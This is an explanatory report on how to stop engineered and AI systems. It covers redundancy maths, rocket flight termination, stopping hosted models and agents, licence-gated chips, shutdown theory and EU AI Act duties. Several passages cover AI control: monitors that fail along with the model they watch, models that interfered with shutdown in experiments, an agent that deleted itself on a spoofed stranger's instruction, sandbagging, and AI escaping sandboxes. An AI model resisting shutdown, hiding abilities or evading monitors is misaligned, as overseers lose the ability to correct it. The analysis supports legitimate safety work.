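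Real channels do not fail independently. The *Guide to Reusable Launch and Reentry Vehicle Reliability Analysis* (2005), from the FAA, the US aviation and space-launch regulator, defines common-cause failures as failures of two or more similar components from a single cause. For example, a flood can reach both channels, or one technician can miswire both. If 5 per cent of dangerous faults disable both channels together, these shared faults contribute 0.05 × 0.44 = 0.022 per cent to the probability of failure. The total is then about 0.024 per cent, or one failure in about 4,100 demands. The second channel still makes the path 18 times more reliable, compared with 170 times if there were no shared faults.

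About nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes from common causes, so a third channel of the same kind would barely change the total. Making the channels different is a better use of the money. TRMC's standard calls for redundant parts to be placed apart, for example on opposite sides of the rocket, and where feasible to face in different directions so that the same shock does not break both. Each half also has its own cables and connectors.

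### Voting between channels

If either of two channels can stop the system, either can also stop it by mistake. Designers can reduce these false trips by requiring both channels to agree, but then one dead channel can block a necessary shutdown. The table below uses the fault rates above and assumes that 5 per cent of failures have a common cause. It also assumes that each channel trips falsely once in ten years, that 5 per cent of these false trips have a common cause, and that technicians repair the channel within a day.

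| Channels needed to stop the system | Missed shutdowns, if faults are independent | Missed shutdowns, with common causes | One false trip every |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only one | 0.44% | 0.44% | 10 years |
| Either of two | 0.0026% | 0.024% | 5 years |
| Both of two | 0.88% | 0.85% | about 200 years |
| Any two of three | 0.0077% | 0.029% | about 200 years |

Requiring both of two channels to trigger a shutdown is the worst choice for safety, since it misses about twice as many shutdowns as a single channel. It makes sense only where a false trip is nearly as dangerous as a missed shutdown. Requiring two out of three channels is a popular compromise. If either of two channels could stop a robot, an operator with 1,000 robots would have about 195 false trips a year. Two-out-of-three voting would reduce that to about five, but it needs a third channel on every robot. If each robot needed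 one real shutdown a year, the fleet would miss about one every four years with the either-of-two arrangement and one every three and a half years with two-out-of-three voting.

All of this describes hardware that wears out or breaks at random. A trained model instead fails on particular inputs, and its copies fail on the same ones, just as identical flight computers share a bug, so a vote among the copies adds little. An operator buying a monitor for an AI system therefore has to check what the two have in common that could make them fail together.

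Suppose an AI gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000, and its monitor misses 2 per cent of dangerous answers in tests. If the two fail independently, a dangerous answer gets through once in 50,000 requests. Now suppose the monitor is the same model with different instructions, and it misses half of the AI's dangerous answers because whatever misleads one misleads the other. Then a dangerous answer gets through once in 2,000 requests, 25 times as often as the test result suggested. The test result could still be correct if the testers used dangerous answers from other models. The monitor's miss rate on mistakes made by the system it watches is therefore the one that matters.

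There is a reasonable case for using the same model as the monitor anyway. A capable model may assess a complicated answer better than any independent monitor the operator can afford, and a weak monitor can easily miss more than half of the failures. But an independent monitor that misses 30 per cent of failures is better than a second copy of the model that misses 50 per cent, even if the copy scores far higher in general tests. Using both and letting either stop the answer would reduce undetected failures to about one in 6,700 requests, if their misses are unrelated.

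### Rockets and the 0.999 rule

Flight termination is probably the strictest test of these ideas, because there are only seconds to act and a failure can kill people on the ground. Under 14 CFR 450.145, the part of the system on the rocket and any part on the ground must each have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. A path that needs both parts could therefore have a reliability of 0.998, or two failures in 1,000 demands.

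According to an FAA notice in the Federal Register (2025), the 0.999 figure is required only when a foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 expected casualties in areas the operator does not control. This calculation assumes the failure has happened, so even a generally reliable rocket needs a strong termination system. A less demanding standard is enough when expected casualties are between 0.001 and 0.01.

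An operator would need 2,995 consecutive successes to demonstrate 0.999 reliability with 95 per cent confidence by trials alone, because 0.999ⁿ first drops below 5 per cent at that number. If one trial failed, the operator would need about 4,740 in total. For comparison, the FAA had licensed a little over 900 launches when SpARC, a committee advising the agency on its launch rules, wrote its report. A NASA practice note, *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems*, reports that the destruct system on the Space Shuttle's boosters had flown more than 70 times without a failure. Even if 70 flights had all been full tests, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 4 per cent.

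In practice, TRMC's standard treats its 0.999 requirement as met if the builder follows the design rules, tests the components thoroughly and tests the whole system before flight. The number is a design target supported by analysis, and nobody has measured it. This approach is sensible for parts such as batteries and detonators, whose failures engineers have studied for decades, but it would be much weaker for an AI monitor, for which no comparable design rules exist.

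### The Starship flight of April 2023

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket. The rocket left its expected path, and its autonomous safety system issued a destruct command. The FAA (2023) wrote to the company that the rocket broke up only "after an unexpected delay". The delay was about 40 seconds. Elon Musk called this "way too long", according to MyRGV (2023), a Texas news site.

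The first two links in the path had worked, since the computer detected the problem and decided to stop the flight. SpaceX said the detonators also fired as expected. But the explosion did not tear the tanks open as intended, and the rocket went on tumbling in one piece. Musk later said the rocket had needed a much longer detonating cord, and that thicker air lower down had probably helped to destroy it. O'Callaghan quotes an engineer who thought the charges just needed to be stronger, which would be an easy fix. The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico, but a professor of launch vehicle design was more worried, because the rocket could have hit people if it had been heading in another direction.

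Forty seconds is 160 times the quarter of a second that most test ranges accept, yet a test that stopped timing when the detonators fired would have recorded a success. TRMC's standard warns that components qualified for one vehicle are not necessarily qualified for another. A charge that can open the tanks of a smaller rocket may leave a larger rocket's tanks intact. An AI operator can make the same mistake by treating confirmation that the stop command arrived as proof that the system stopped. The test should end by measuring what the system is doing, such as whether the vehicle is still moving or the software is still sending orders.

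The investigation produced 63 corrective actions, which covered the launch pad, the rocket's hardware, and further analysis and testing of the safety system. Before it could launch again, SpaceX had to show that it had carried out the ones related to public safety.

Other flights have gone wrong at the decision stage. In 2017, safety staff lost contact with Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket after four minutes and destroyed it at an altitude of 224 kilometres. The company traced the loss of data to a programming error in ground equipment, so this was a false trip. Reliable hardware also doesn't help if the operator has a strong reason not to use it. In 1996, a Chinese Long March rocket veered off course at launch and crashed near a village. The government reported six deaths, while independent reports suggest hundreds. The rocket had a termination system, but a retired US Air Force officer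 told O'Callaghan that China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

Some vehicles may not have an independent way to stop. SpARC argues that if a winged spacecraft loses control while returning to Earth, the likely cause is failed control surfaces, and a system meant to steer it away from people would need those same surfaces. Blowing it up would scatter debris over the area the operator wanted to protect. The committee therefore wants such vehicles exempted from the requirement that leads operators towards flight termination. The alternative is to prove that the vehicle is reliable, which could take 87,000 flights without a failure under the FAA's guidance.

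### Tests and drills

In the calculation above, testing monthly instead of yearly would reduce a single channel's failure probability from 0.44 per cent to 0.037 per cent, nearly as much as adding a second channel. But if technicians have to disconnect the channel for an hour to test it, and the system keeps running in the meantime, the tests themselves leave it unprotected. With τ for the duration of a test, the total is about

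λT/2 + τ/T

which is lowest when T = √(2τ/λ). For a one-hour test and the fault rate above, that is about 1,400 hours, or roughly every two months, and the failure probability is then 0.14 per cent. Testing every month would make it slightly worse. An operator who can stop the system during the test avoids this problem altogether.

The formula assumes that a test finds every fault. If a yearly test misses one type of fault in ten, those faults build up, and over ten years of service the average failure probability nearly doubles, to 0.83 per cent. This is why TRMC wants tests to cover the whole system and not just its parts. An autonomous termination unit must accept simulated flight data while in its final flight configuration. Testers must feed faults into the fail-safe circuits to see whether the circuits respond, and if they disconnect a tracking cable for a test, they must recheck the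 connection afterwards.

People who make the shutdown decision need drills too. US launch rules require the operator to specify, by name or position, who may order an abort, and to give that person direct access to the real-time information needed for the decision. A drill can measure how long the decision takes, and the operator should use that figure in the time budget. The first drills can be held at quiet times, but at least some should happen when staff are busy. Waymo's remote staff handled dark traffic lights well enough until hundreds of requests arrived together. A full drill, in which the operator stops the system and runs on the fallback, is the best evidence that the shutdown and the fallback both work. It also gives the people in charge practice at ordering a shutdown, so doubt is less likely to delay the first real one.

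### The switch as a target

An attacker might trigger an important system's shutdown control, perhaps to take down a company's defences before a theft, or disable it so that a dangerous system keeps running. Protecting against one of these attacks can make the other easier. If the stop command needs a password, strangers can't shut the system down, but neither can the operator when the password server is down.

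Voting helps here as well. Suppose that three people can authorise a shutdown, that each has a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable in time, and that an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of stealing any one person's credentials:

| People needed to order a shutdown | Operator cannot stop the system | Attacker can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.01% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.03% |
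| All three | 14% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three people to confirm a shutdown again looks like the best compromise, but the calculation again assumes that their votes are independent. If all three log in through the same identity service, an attacker who breaks into it controls every vote, and an outage blocks them all. Confirmation also has to fit within the time available for the shutdown. Two people can confirm the shutdown of a scan-reading model, but they could not respond in time to stop a car about to hit someone, so an automatic stop should not wait for them.

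Some fail-safe designs make it easier for an attacker to shut a system down. If a drone comes down whenever it loses its control signal, anyone with a radio jammer can bring it down. For certain remotely piloted aircraft with two control links, TRMC allows a design that reacts only when both links are lost, which makes shutdowns caused by jamming or accident less likely. The standard also warns about faults that stop the system from recognising that it has lost a valid signal. An attacker could create the same problem by recording the "all is well" message and playing it back, so each message should carry a timestamp and a cryptographic signature that only the legitimate sender can produce.

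TRMC's rules on independence help protect against attacks as well as accidents. The termination software must not have hidden features or back doors, reviewers from outside the development team must check it, and a vehicle's ordinary control system must not be able to override its independent termination system. An equivalent rule for AI systems would prevent the model, and anyone who breaks into it, from changing the monitor, its thresholds or the stop command. The operator also has to guard against false alarms that attackers trigger with unusual inputs.

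The longer a system takes to restart, the more attractive its shutdown switch is to an attacker. Unlike a rocket destroyed in flight, most AI systems can run again once they pass their restart checks. If those checks take a week, an attacker with one stolen password can cause a week's outage. An operator who has kept a verified copy of the system and practised the restart procedure might need only a few hours. Even then, the switch should stay out of use until somebody has found out how the attacker got in.

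## Stopping hosted models and AI agents

A large hosted model runs in many places at once, whereas a rocket's shutdown path ends at one set of explosive charges. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* concludes that there is "no single plug to pull". The model's provider copies the weights onto thousands of servers in several data centres, and a routing program sends each request to a free copy. Switching off one server, or a whole building, mostly sends the requests elsewhere, because engineers design such services to survive that kind of failure.

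The closest thing a hosted model has to an off switch is its gateway, the group of computers that receives customers' requests. Closing it cuts off those customers within seconds, but the provider's staff and internal programs may still reach the model by another route, and some providers let cloud companies serve the model through separate gateways. The provider can instead order every copy of the model to stop, but if the order reaches only 99.9 per cent of 5,000 copies, five keep running.

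AI agents divide control among more parties. The model only produces text, such as a request to send an email, and a separate program with access to the email account carries out the request. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that this program is conventional software, so conventional measures can stop it whatever the model produces. But the program may run on a customer's computers, while a provider runs the model and a third company hosts the email account, so each of the three can stop only its own part.

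### Five controls and who holds them

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves running | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | All new output from the model | Agent programs and the actions they have already started | The provider, and any cloud company that serves its own copies |
| Suspend accounts | Selected customers' use of the model | Everyone else's use | The provider or cloud company |
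| Revoke credentials and tools | An agent's access to email, files or payments | The model, the agent program and any access that the operator overlooked | The owner of each account and the company that runs the service |
| Limit computing power | Work above the limit | Work below it | The provider or cloud company |
| Cut power to hardware | Everything on those machines | Copies at other sites, and weights in storage | The data centre's operator |

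An agent program can keep running after the model behind it is stopped. Developers can set the program to switch to another company's model when a request fails, and the agent then continues working with the same bank login. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the process it takes part in.

Suspending accounts works only if the provider can identify which customers to suspend. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

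Revoking an agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other services, is usually more precise. According to Axios, the software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that blocks an agent's credentials, and an operator can use it to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. However, revocation does not always take effect immediately. Many services issue a digital pass that is valid for a fixed period, and some check only its signature and expiry date. If the pass lasts an hour, the agent may be able to use it for up to an hour after the operator revokes its credentials.

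A limit on computing power slows a system down. If an operator cuts 1,000 copies of an agent to ten, the agents do about 99 per cent less each hour, but a single copy can still make a ruinous payment. The limit is more useful against harms that grow with volume, such as spam.

Cutting the power reliably stops the machines it reaches, but it also interrupts service to unrelated customers and may destroy records in the machines' memory that investigators need. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological hurdles to restrictions at the level of a data centre, such as kill switches for its chips.

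Someone also has to decide which control to use. Axios reports that an AI monitor at OpenAI alerts staff to dangerous behaviour by an agent, and that staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Stopping is the default, as it is in a reactor's technical specifications. But an agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 actions in that time. It would be safer to block payments and deletions as soon as the alert arrives and give staff the 30 minutes to decide about everything else. OpenAI says it is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

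The stop command should go to the program and the accounts, so that stopping doesn't depend on the model's response. Perez describes an agent that followed a stranger's instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges, because the stranger had copied the owner's display name. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) found that stop messages aimed at the model halt agents only some of the time, depending on the model, and also stop harmless agents.

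### An agent stopped halfway through a task

Suppose a company's agent starts paying 60 suppliers at 9:00, one a minute. It is also converting a file of 300 suppliers' bank details to a new format. It has started two other agents, called sub-agents, with their own instructions and logins. One emails suppliers to say their money is on its way, and the other will ask for missing receipts at 6 p.m. Just before 9:25, a monitor detects that the agent is misreading amounts in foreign currencies, and the operator halts it.

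By then 24 payments have gone through. The shutdown has prevented another 35, but it has not fixed the problems the agent left behind. The agent sent the 25th payment to the bank and stopped before getting a reply, so nobody at the company knows whether the supplier has the money. The file has 140 records in the new format and 160 in the old, and the accounting software cannot reliably read either version. The first sub-agent is still sending emails, and the second is waiting for 6 p.m.

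Restarting the agent from the beginning would pay the first 24 suppliers twice. The program can avoid this by writing each action to a log before carrying it out, then adding the result. The 25th payment will appear as an attempt without a result, and staff can look it up at the bank. The log has to be somewhere the agent cannot edit it. The program can also give every payment a unique reference and use a bank that rejects repeats, so the money moves only once even if a restarted agent tries to pay the same invoice again.

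The file needs a different remedy, which database engineers call a transaction. The program makes all 300 changes to a copy and then replaces the original in a single step. No matter when the operator stops the agent, the company has either the complete old file or the complete new one.

If the bank holds each payment for 30 minutes, it will not release the first until 9:30, so the company can still cancel all 25. If the alarm had come at 10:00, about half of the 60 payments would already have left. Once a payment has left, the company can only ask for the money back, and the supplier may refuse or have gone out of business. The company cannot recall the emails and can only send a correction.

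The sub-agents are easy to overlook because the operator may not know they exist. One solution is to give them logins that expire after five minutes unless the main agent's program renews them. Halting the main agent then stops both sub-agents within five minutes, including the one waiting for 6 p.m., which will resume without a valid login. This is fail-safe because nobody has to find the sub-agents first.

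The operator could also let the agent finish its current step before stopping, as a robot arm brakes before its power goes off. That suits a file conversion but not a payment of the wrong amount. According to Perez, many agents in use still lack safeguards such as transactions.

### Copies outside the operator's reach

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the file and run it. The developer cannot stop those copies by closing a gateway, suspending a customer account or cutting the power, so a recall depends on people agreeing to delete them. If 100,000 people have the file and 99.9 per cent delete it when asked, 100 copies remain, and anyone who kept one can upload it again. Stolen weights create the same problem.

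Credentials are a partial exception, because other companies control them. A bank can close an account that a dangerous agent is using, no matter who runs the model, and a cloud company can refuse to rent it computers. Barnett and colleagues suggest strict identity checks at cloud providers, online financial services and freelance hiring websites to make it harder for a runaway AI to acquire resources.

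They consider it fairly straightforward to shut down an AI confined to data centres but are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers. Their list of possible last resorts to research includes switching off parts of the electricity grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse. Either could easily do more harm than the AI.

Developers who publish a model's weights give up the ability to stop every copy of it, so they have to justify publication with tests done beforehand. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to restricting the release of dangerous models. A model that ran only on particular hardware would be much less useful to a thief, but they report that no working prototype exists.

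Open weights also have advantages for safety. A hospital with its own copy of a model keeps its service when a provider shuts down a hosted one, and outside researchers can examine the weights for faults. The hospital can follow the shutdown rule for its copy as well as a provider could, but the rule is hard to enforce against people who have a copy and don't want to stop using it.

### Chips that need a licence to run

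In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid "operating license", according to Axios. A protected circuit on such a chip could check a digitally signed licence with an expiry date and stop the chip when the licence ran out. The design is fail-safe because the licensing authority could stop the chip by declining to renew its licence, without having to find the machine or send it a command.

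Shorter licences make a deliberate shutdown faster but leave less time to repair an accidental failure of the licensing service. If each licence lasts 24 hours and chips renew every 12, every chip has between 12 and 24 hours left when the authority stops issuing licences, so the shutdown takes up to a day. If the service breaks down by accident, its engineers have at least 12 hours to repair it before the first chips stop. With one-hour licences renewed every half hour, a deliberate shutdown would take an hour at most, but an accidental failure lasting an hour would halt every licensed chip.

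Existing chips would not have the circuit. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If every new chip during such a period needed a licence, nine-tenths of computing power would be under control by the end. The remaining tenth would equal all the computing power the world had at the start, which is enough to run any model that existed then.

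A licence also applies to a whole chip, so withholding it stops everything the chip runs. A chip that runs a faulty agent may also be used to analyse hospital scans, and that work would stop too. The agent's operator, however, can move it to chips whose licences are still valid. An authority could issue licences only for approved models, but each chip would then have to identify the model it was running, and users could disguise a forbidden model.

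The security problems are at least as hard. The owner of a chip can spend years attacking it in private, for example by turning back its clock or replaying an old licence. Designers can block these simple attacks with a counter that only moves forward and a fresh random number in each renewal request. Protecting the secret key that signs the licences matters more, because anyone who stole it could license any chip. Someone who broke into the licensing service could shut down every chip that relied on it. Governments may also refuse to run hospitals or power grids on chips that another country can switch off.

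Axios reports that versions of the technology for controlling AI through chip hardware already exist. CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attacks, and countries would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge AI chips. Barnett and colleagues give this kind of control their lowest readiness rating. These judgments are compatible because a check could stop an ordinary customer but fail against a government with a laboratory.

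### The off-switch game

A system that pursues a goal may have a reason to interfere with all these controls. An agent with 60 invoices to pay can't finish if someone stops it at the 25th, so avoiding the stop serves its goal even if it has no instinct for self-preservation. Some leading models have interfered with shutdown in controlled experiments. Perez notes that these experiments show interference can happen but don't measure how often it does.

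In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked when a machine would do better to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot with a plan has three options. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the switch; tell a person about the plan and wait for them to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth zero. The robot aims to benefit the person but is unsure how much the plan is worth to them.

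Suppose the robot estimates an 80 per cent chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 20 per cent chance that it costs them 30. Acting at once is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

on average. If the robot waits, a person who always judges correctly will allow the good plan and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. The robot therefore gains 6 by leaving the switch alone.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth

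0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 30 = 8 − 14e

which is more than 2 as long as *e* is below about 43 per cent. (In the paper's own version, the person makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake.) The result changes as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's estimate that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the person never errs | Value of waiting, if the person errs 5% of the time | Error rate above which the robot bypasses the switch |
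|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 8 | 7.3 | 43% |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 2.9% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 | 0% |

The robot leaves the switch alone because the person's decision gives it information about the plan. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting in the first case would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to act. A robot that is certain its plan is good has nothing to learn, so it will bypass anyone who ever makes a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that leaves its switch alone must have some uncertainty.

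A robot is sometimes right to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the toddler an off switch. A robot can also be too uncertain, because it cannot choose a useful plan to propose if it has no idea what people want. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the need for a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality.

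The game assumes that developers can build a robot that aims to benefit people and accurately estimates its own uncertainty. Such estimates are least reliable when the system is outside its tested parameters, which is when the operator may need the switch. The game also has only one decision, and the robot can learn only from the person's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

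### Safe interruptibility

A machine that learns by trial and error can also learn to avoid interruptions without planning to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Its average reward for going out falls to 0.5, and it learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but taught it to avoid the place where people switch it off.

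Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as well as the best agent that nobody will ever interrupt again. They treat an interruption as a temporary override of the robot's actions, so that it does not look like part of the task. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning values a situation by the best action available there. Outdoors, the best action is carrying a box, which is worth 1, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa, another learning method, uses the action the robot actually takes next. Half the time, that is a forced return worth nothing, so the value of going out is 0.5 again. A small change fixes Sarsa by updating it with the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

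The proof requires the stop button to fail sometimes during learning, with a chance of failure that shrinks towards zero, because a robot that a person always interrupted in the same situation might never explore enough to learn what to do there. In the proof for a very general type of agent, the button would still fail about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps. That would be unacceptable on a rocket, whose termination system has to work 999 times in 1,000. Developers can avoid the problem by finishing the training somewhere harmless and then freezing the weights, but this is not possible for a system that continues to learn in use.

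It is also unclear how far the result extends to current AI models. Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the model directly towards actions that earned a reward. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), these methods are not safely interruptible, although a simple modification sometimes makes them so. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to leave its work in good order. Orseau and Armstrong say that planned interruptions, for which an agent should prepare, may need a completely different solution.

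### Thornley's results on shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked in 2024 whether an agent could pursue goals competently without preventing or causing its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out Thornley's first theorem and its six assumptions. Most are standard conditions of consistent choice, such as that an agent which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most disputed assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the shutdown button, not about the tampering itself.

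The theorem shows that such an agent will prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome in which it keeps running, and will cause the press if it prefers the outcome in which it stops. For example, suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to an agent and stopping halfway is worth 4. Someone will press the button with a probability of 50 per cent, but the agent can lower this to 10 per cent or raise it to 90:

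| Value of stopping halfway | Agent prevents the press | Agent leaves the button alone | Agent causes the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4 | 7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 10.2 | 11 | 11.8 |

Rewarding an agent for being stopped removes its reason to interfere with the stop button only if the reward makes being stopped exactly as valuable to the agent as continuing to run. Even then, the agent has no positive reason to leave the button alone.

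Penalizing interference does not solve the problem either, because a valuable enough task outweighs any finite penalty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore gives the stop command absolute priority, so the agent compares options by task value only after ruling out those that evade shutdown. An agent that follows the stop command can still leave a file half converted, and Perez notes that this approach works only if the surrounding infrastructure can reach a safe state.

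Thornley proposes training agents that have preferences only between outcomes of the same length. Such an agent would prefer collecting five coins in a ten-minute run to collecting three, but would have no preference between a ten-minute run and a twenty-minute one. It would therefore gain nothing, by its own standards, from extending its run. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid-based games to collect as many coins as possible in each length of run while choosing among the available lengths at random. According to Thorstad, the agents came close to the best possible results on both measures.

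Thorstad objects that choosing between long and short runs at random can greatly reduce what an agent earns. If a long run earns 100 coins and a short run earns one, the agent averages about 50, half of what an ordinary agent would earn. The loss should be small when the operator alone decides how long an agent runs, because the agent then doesn't choose the length. But many ordinary actions, such as avoiding a crash, also affect how long a run lasts.

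Thorstad also thinks the theorem proves less than it may seem to, because it assumes a situation in which nobody has asked the agent to stop. A request is evidence that something is wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may comply simply because it was asked. Thorstad compares this with a dog that wants to eat something it has found but drops it when told to. The objection is reasonable for a system that works as its developers intended, but weaker for the systems that a shutdown rule is meant to cover. Once a system has departed from its tested parameters, the operator can no longer assume that it responds to requests as it did in testing.

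### An AI whose main goal is to be shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes making shutdown an AI's primary goal and useful work its secondary one. An AI too weak to shut itself down would do the work, but one capable enough to be dangerous would find a way to shut itself down first, as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

The AI would run inside two sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, one within the other. The outer one would be as strong as engineers could make it. The inner one would be deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it and reach a simple, reliable shutdown button just outside. Developers worried about an AI gaining free access to the internet could set up a web page that shuts it down as soon as it visits. Developers worried about manipulation could have the inner sandbox open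 when the AI solves puzzles about what other people are thinking, which would be easier than manipulating a real person.

Suppose that a capability score of 60 is dangerous and that the inner sandbox opens at 40. A developer builds models that score 30 and then 50, and plans one that will score 70. The first model cannot get out, so it works. The second gets out and presses the button, and the developer cancels the third. Conitzer states this argument as an informal theorem, under which nobody ever creates a dangerous AI, and lists the assumptions it needs:

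- For every dangerous ability, a weaker version must be enough to open the inner sandbox, so developers have to anticipate all of them.
- Developers must test a model in the range between escape and danger before they try anything stronger. A jump from 30 to 70 would give no warning.
- A model that can reach the button must press it immediately.
- Developers must then stop building stronger models.

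The last assumption may be the hardest to meet. If a company has spent billions on a model that keeps switching itself off, it has a strong incentive to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer recognises this danger and also warns of an arms race in which developers accept increasing risks.

The third assumption could fail if the AI chose a destructive way to shut itself down, first created other AIs to make sure it stayed off, or delayed while it changed the world to improve its chances of success. Conitzer would reduce these risks by specifying a quick and graceful shutdown in the goal, but training may not produce exactly the goal developers intended.

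Even a harmless shutdown could come at a bad time, because people might depend on the AI for years before it escaped. If a newly published discovery made the escape possible, older versions might escape too, and users would need a fallback that did not rely on any of these models. To make a late escape less likely, Conitzer suggests puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves.

The proposal is attractive mainly because it changes the incentive to hide abilities. An AI that gains by staying in use may do better to perform badly on a test of dangerous skills, whereas an AI built as proposed would gain by showing what it could do. Conitzer presents the method as an addition to other safety measures. It could cover cases that ordinary tests may miss, where a model becomes more capable than its testers realised. It would not help with a hospital model that has begun to miss tumours,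 because that model has become less capable.

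## Legal duties to be able to stop a system

Operators can choose whether to build most of the stopping controls described so far, but the law requires such controls for some systems, including high-risk AI in the European Union, industrial machines, trading algorithms, American weapons and the AI that US federal agencies use. Some of these laws require only a means of stopping the system. A company could comply by installing a stop button and never using it, so these laws protect people only if someone is also required to use the button.

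### New dates for the EU AI Act

The AI Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The duties on stopping cover only high-risk systems, and none applies yet as of December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as screening job applicants, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI that falls under EU product-safety law, such as software in medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year longer than before.

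A system already on the market by then stays exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. The provider can keep selling new units of the same model. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

An unchanged design is weak evidence that a system is still safe, as the COVID-19 mortality model shows. The exemption may also discourage repairs. If retraining counts as a significant design change, a provider has to meet all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems when it retrains a drifting model, but not when it leaves the model alone.

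The Omnibus also narrowed the group of systems that count as safety components, which is one of the grounds for classing a system as high-risk. AI that a factory uses only for convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For products covered by certain safety laws, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it can limit the Act's requirements because those laws already give equal protection. The limits could apply to the articles on the stop button, robustness and correction.

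### A stop button without a trigger

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the Act's rules on human oversight as amended in July 2026, requires a provider to enable the people who oversee a system to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then halt in a safe state.

This duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider must build oversight measures into the system only when that is technically feasible, and can leave some measures for the deployer to put in place. For example, the provider of a model that ranks job applications might argue that the model needs no stop button because the employer can ignore the ranking.

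Article 14 deals with two of the five parts of the shutdown rule, the means of stopping and the safe state. It partly deals with detection, since overseers must be able to monitor the system and notice anomalies. It sets no limits, does not mention restoration and leaves the decision to stop to the overseer. It does not expressly require an automatic stop, so it offers little protection against a system that can do harm within half a second.

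The provider has to work out what "safe state" means. Halting the recruitment model prevents new rejections but doesn't help the applicants it wrongly rejected last week. A better safe state would pass new applications to a person and send recent rejections back for review. A separate clause of the Act requires that overseers be able to reverse the system's output, so they at least have the power to overturn those rejections.

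The European Commission's *Article 15* comes closer to setting a tested limit. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lives, and providers must declare the accuracy levels in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the level at which the provider tested and validated the system, and any known circumstances that could affect that level.

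However, the provider chooses how to measure accuracy, and one overall figure can hide a serious departure. Suppose a model is 94 per cent accurate for patients of all ages, and one patient in ten is under 40. If its accuracy for those younger patients falls to 64 per cent, the overall figure falls only to 91 per cent. Declaring an accuracy level for each important group of patients would reveal the fault.

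Fail-safe plans are optional even in this binding article. Robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans", and the article omits Recital 75's phrase about operation outside predetermined boundaries. The Commission is supposed to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods that would make the duty more precise. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions.

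### Suspending use and correcting the system

The Act's clearest duty to stop falls on the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must monitor the system according to its instructions. A deployer with reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor, as well as the authorities. The deployer does not need proof of harm, and a drift alarm that staff have checked could be reason enough.

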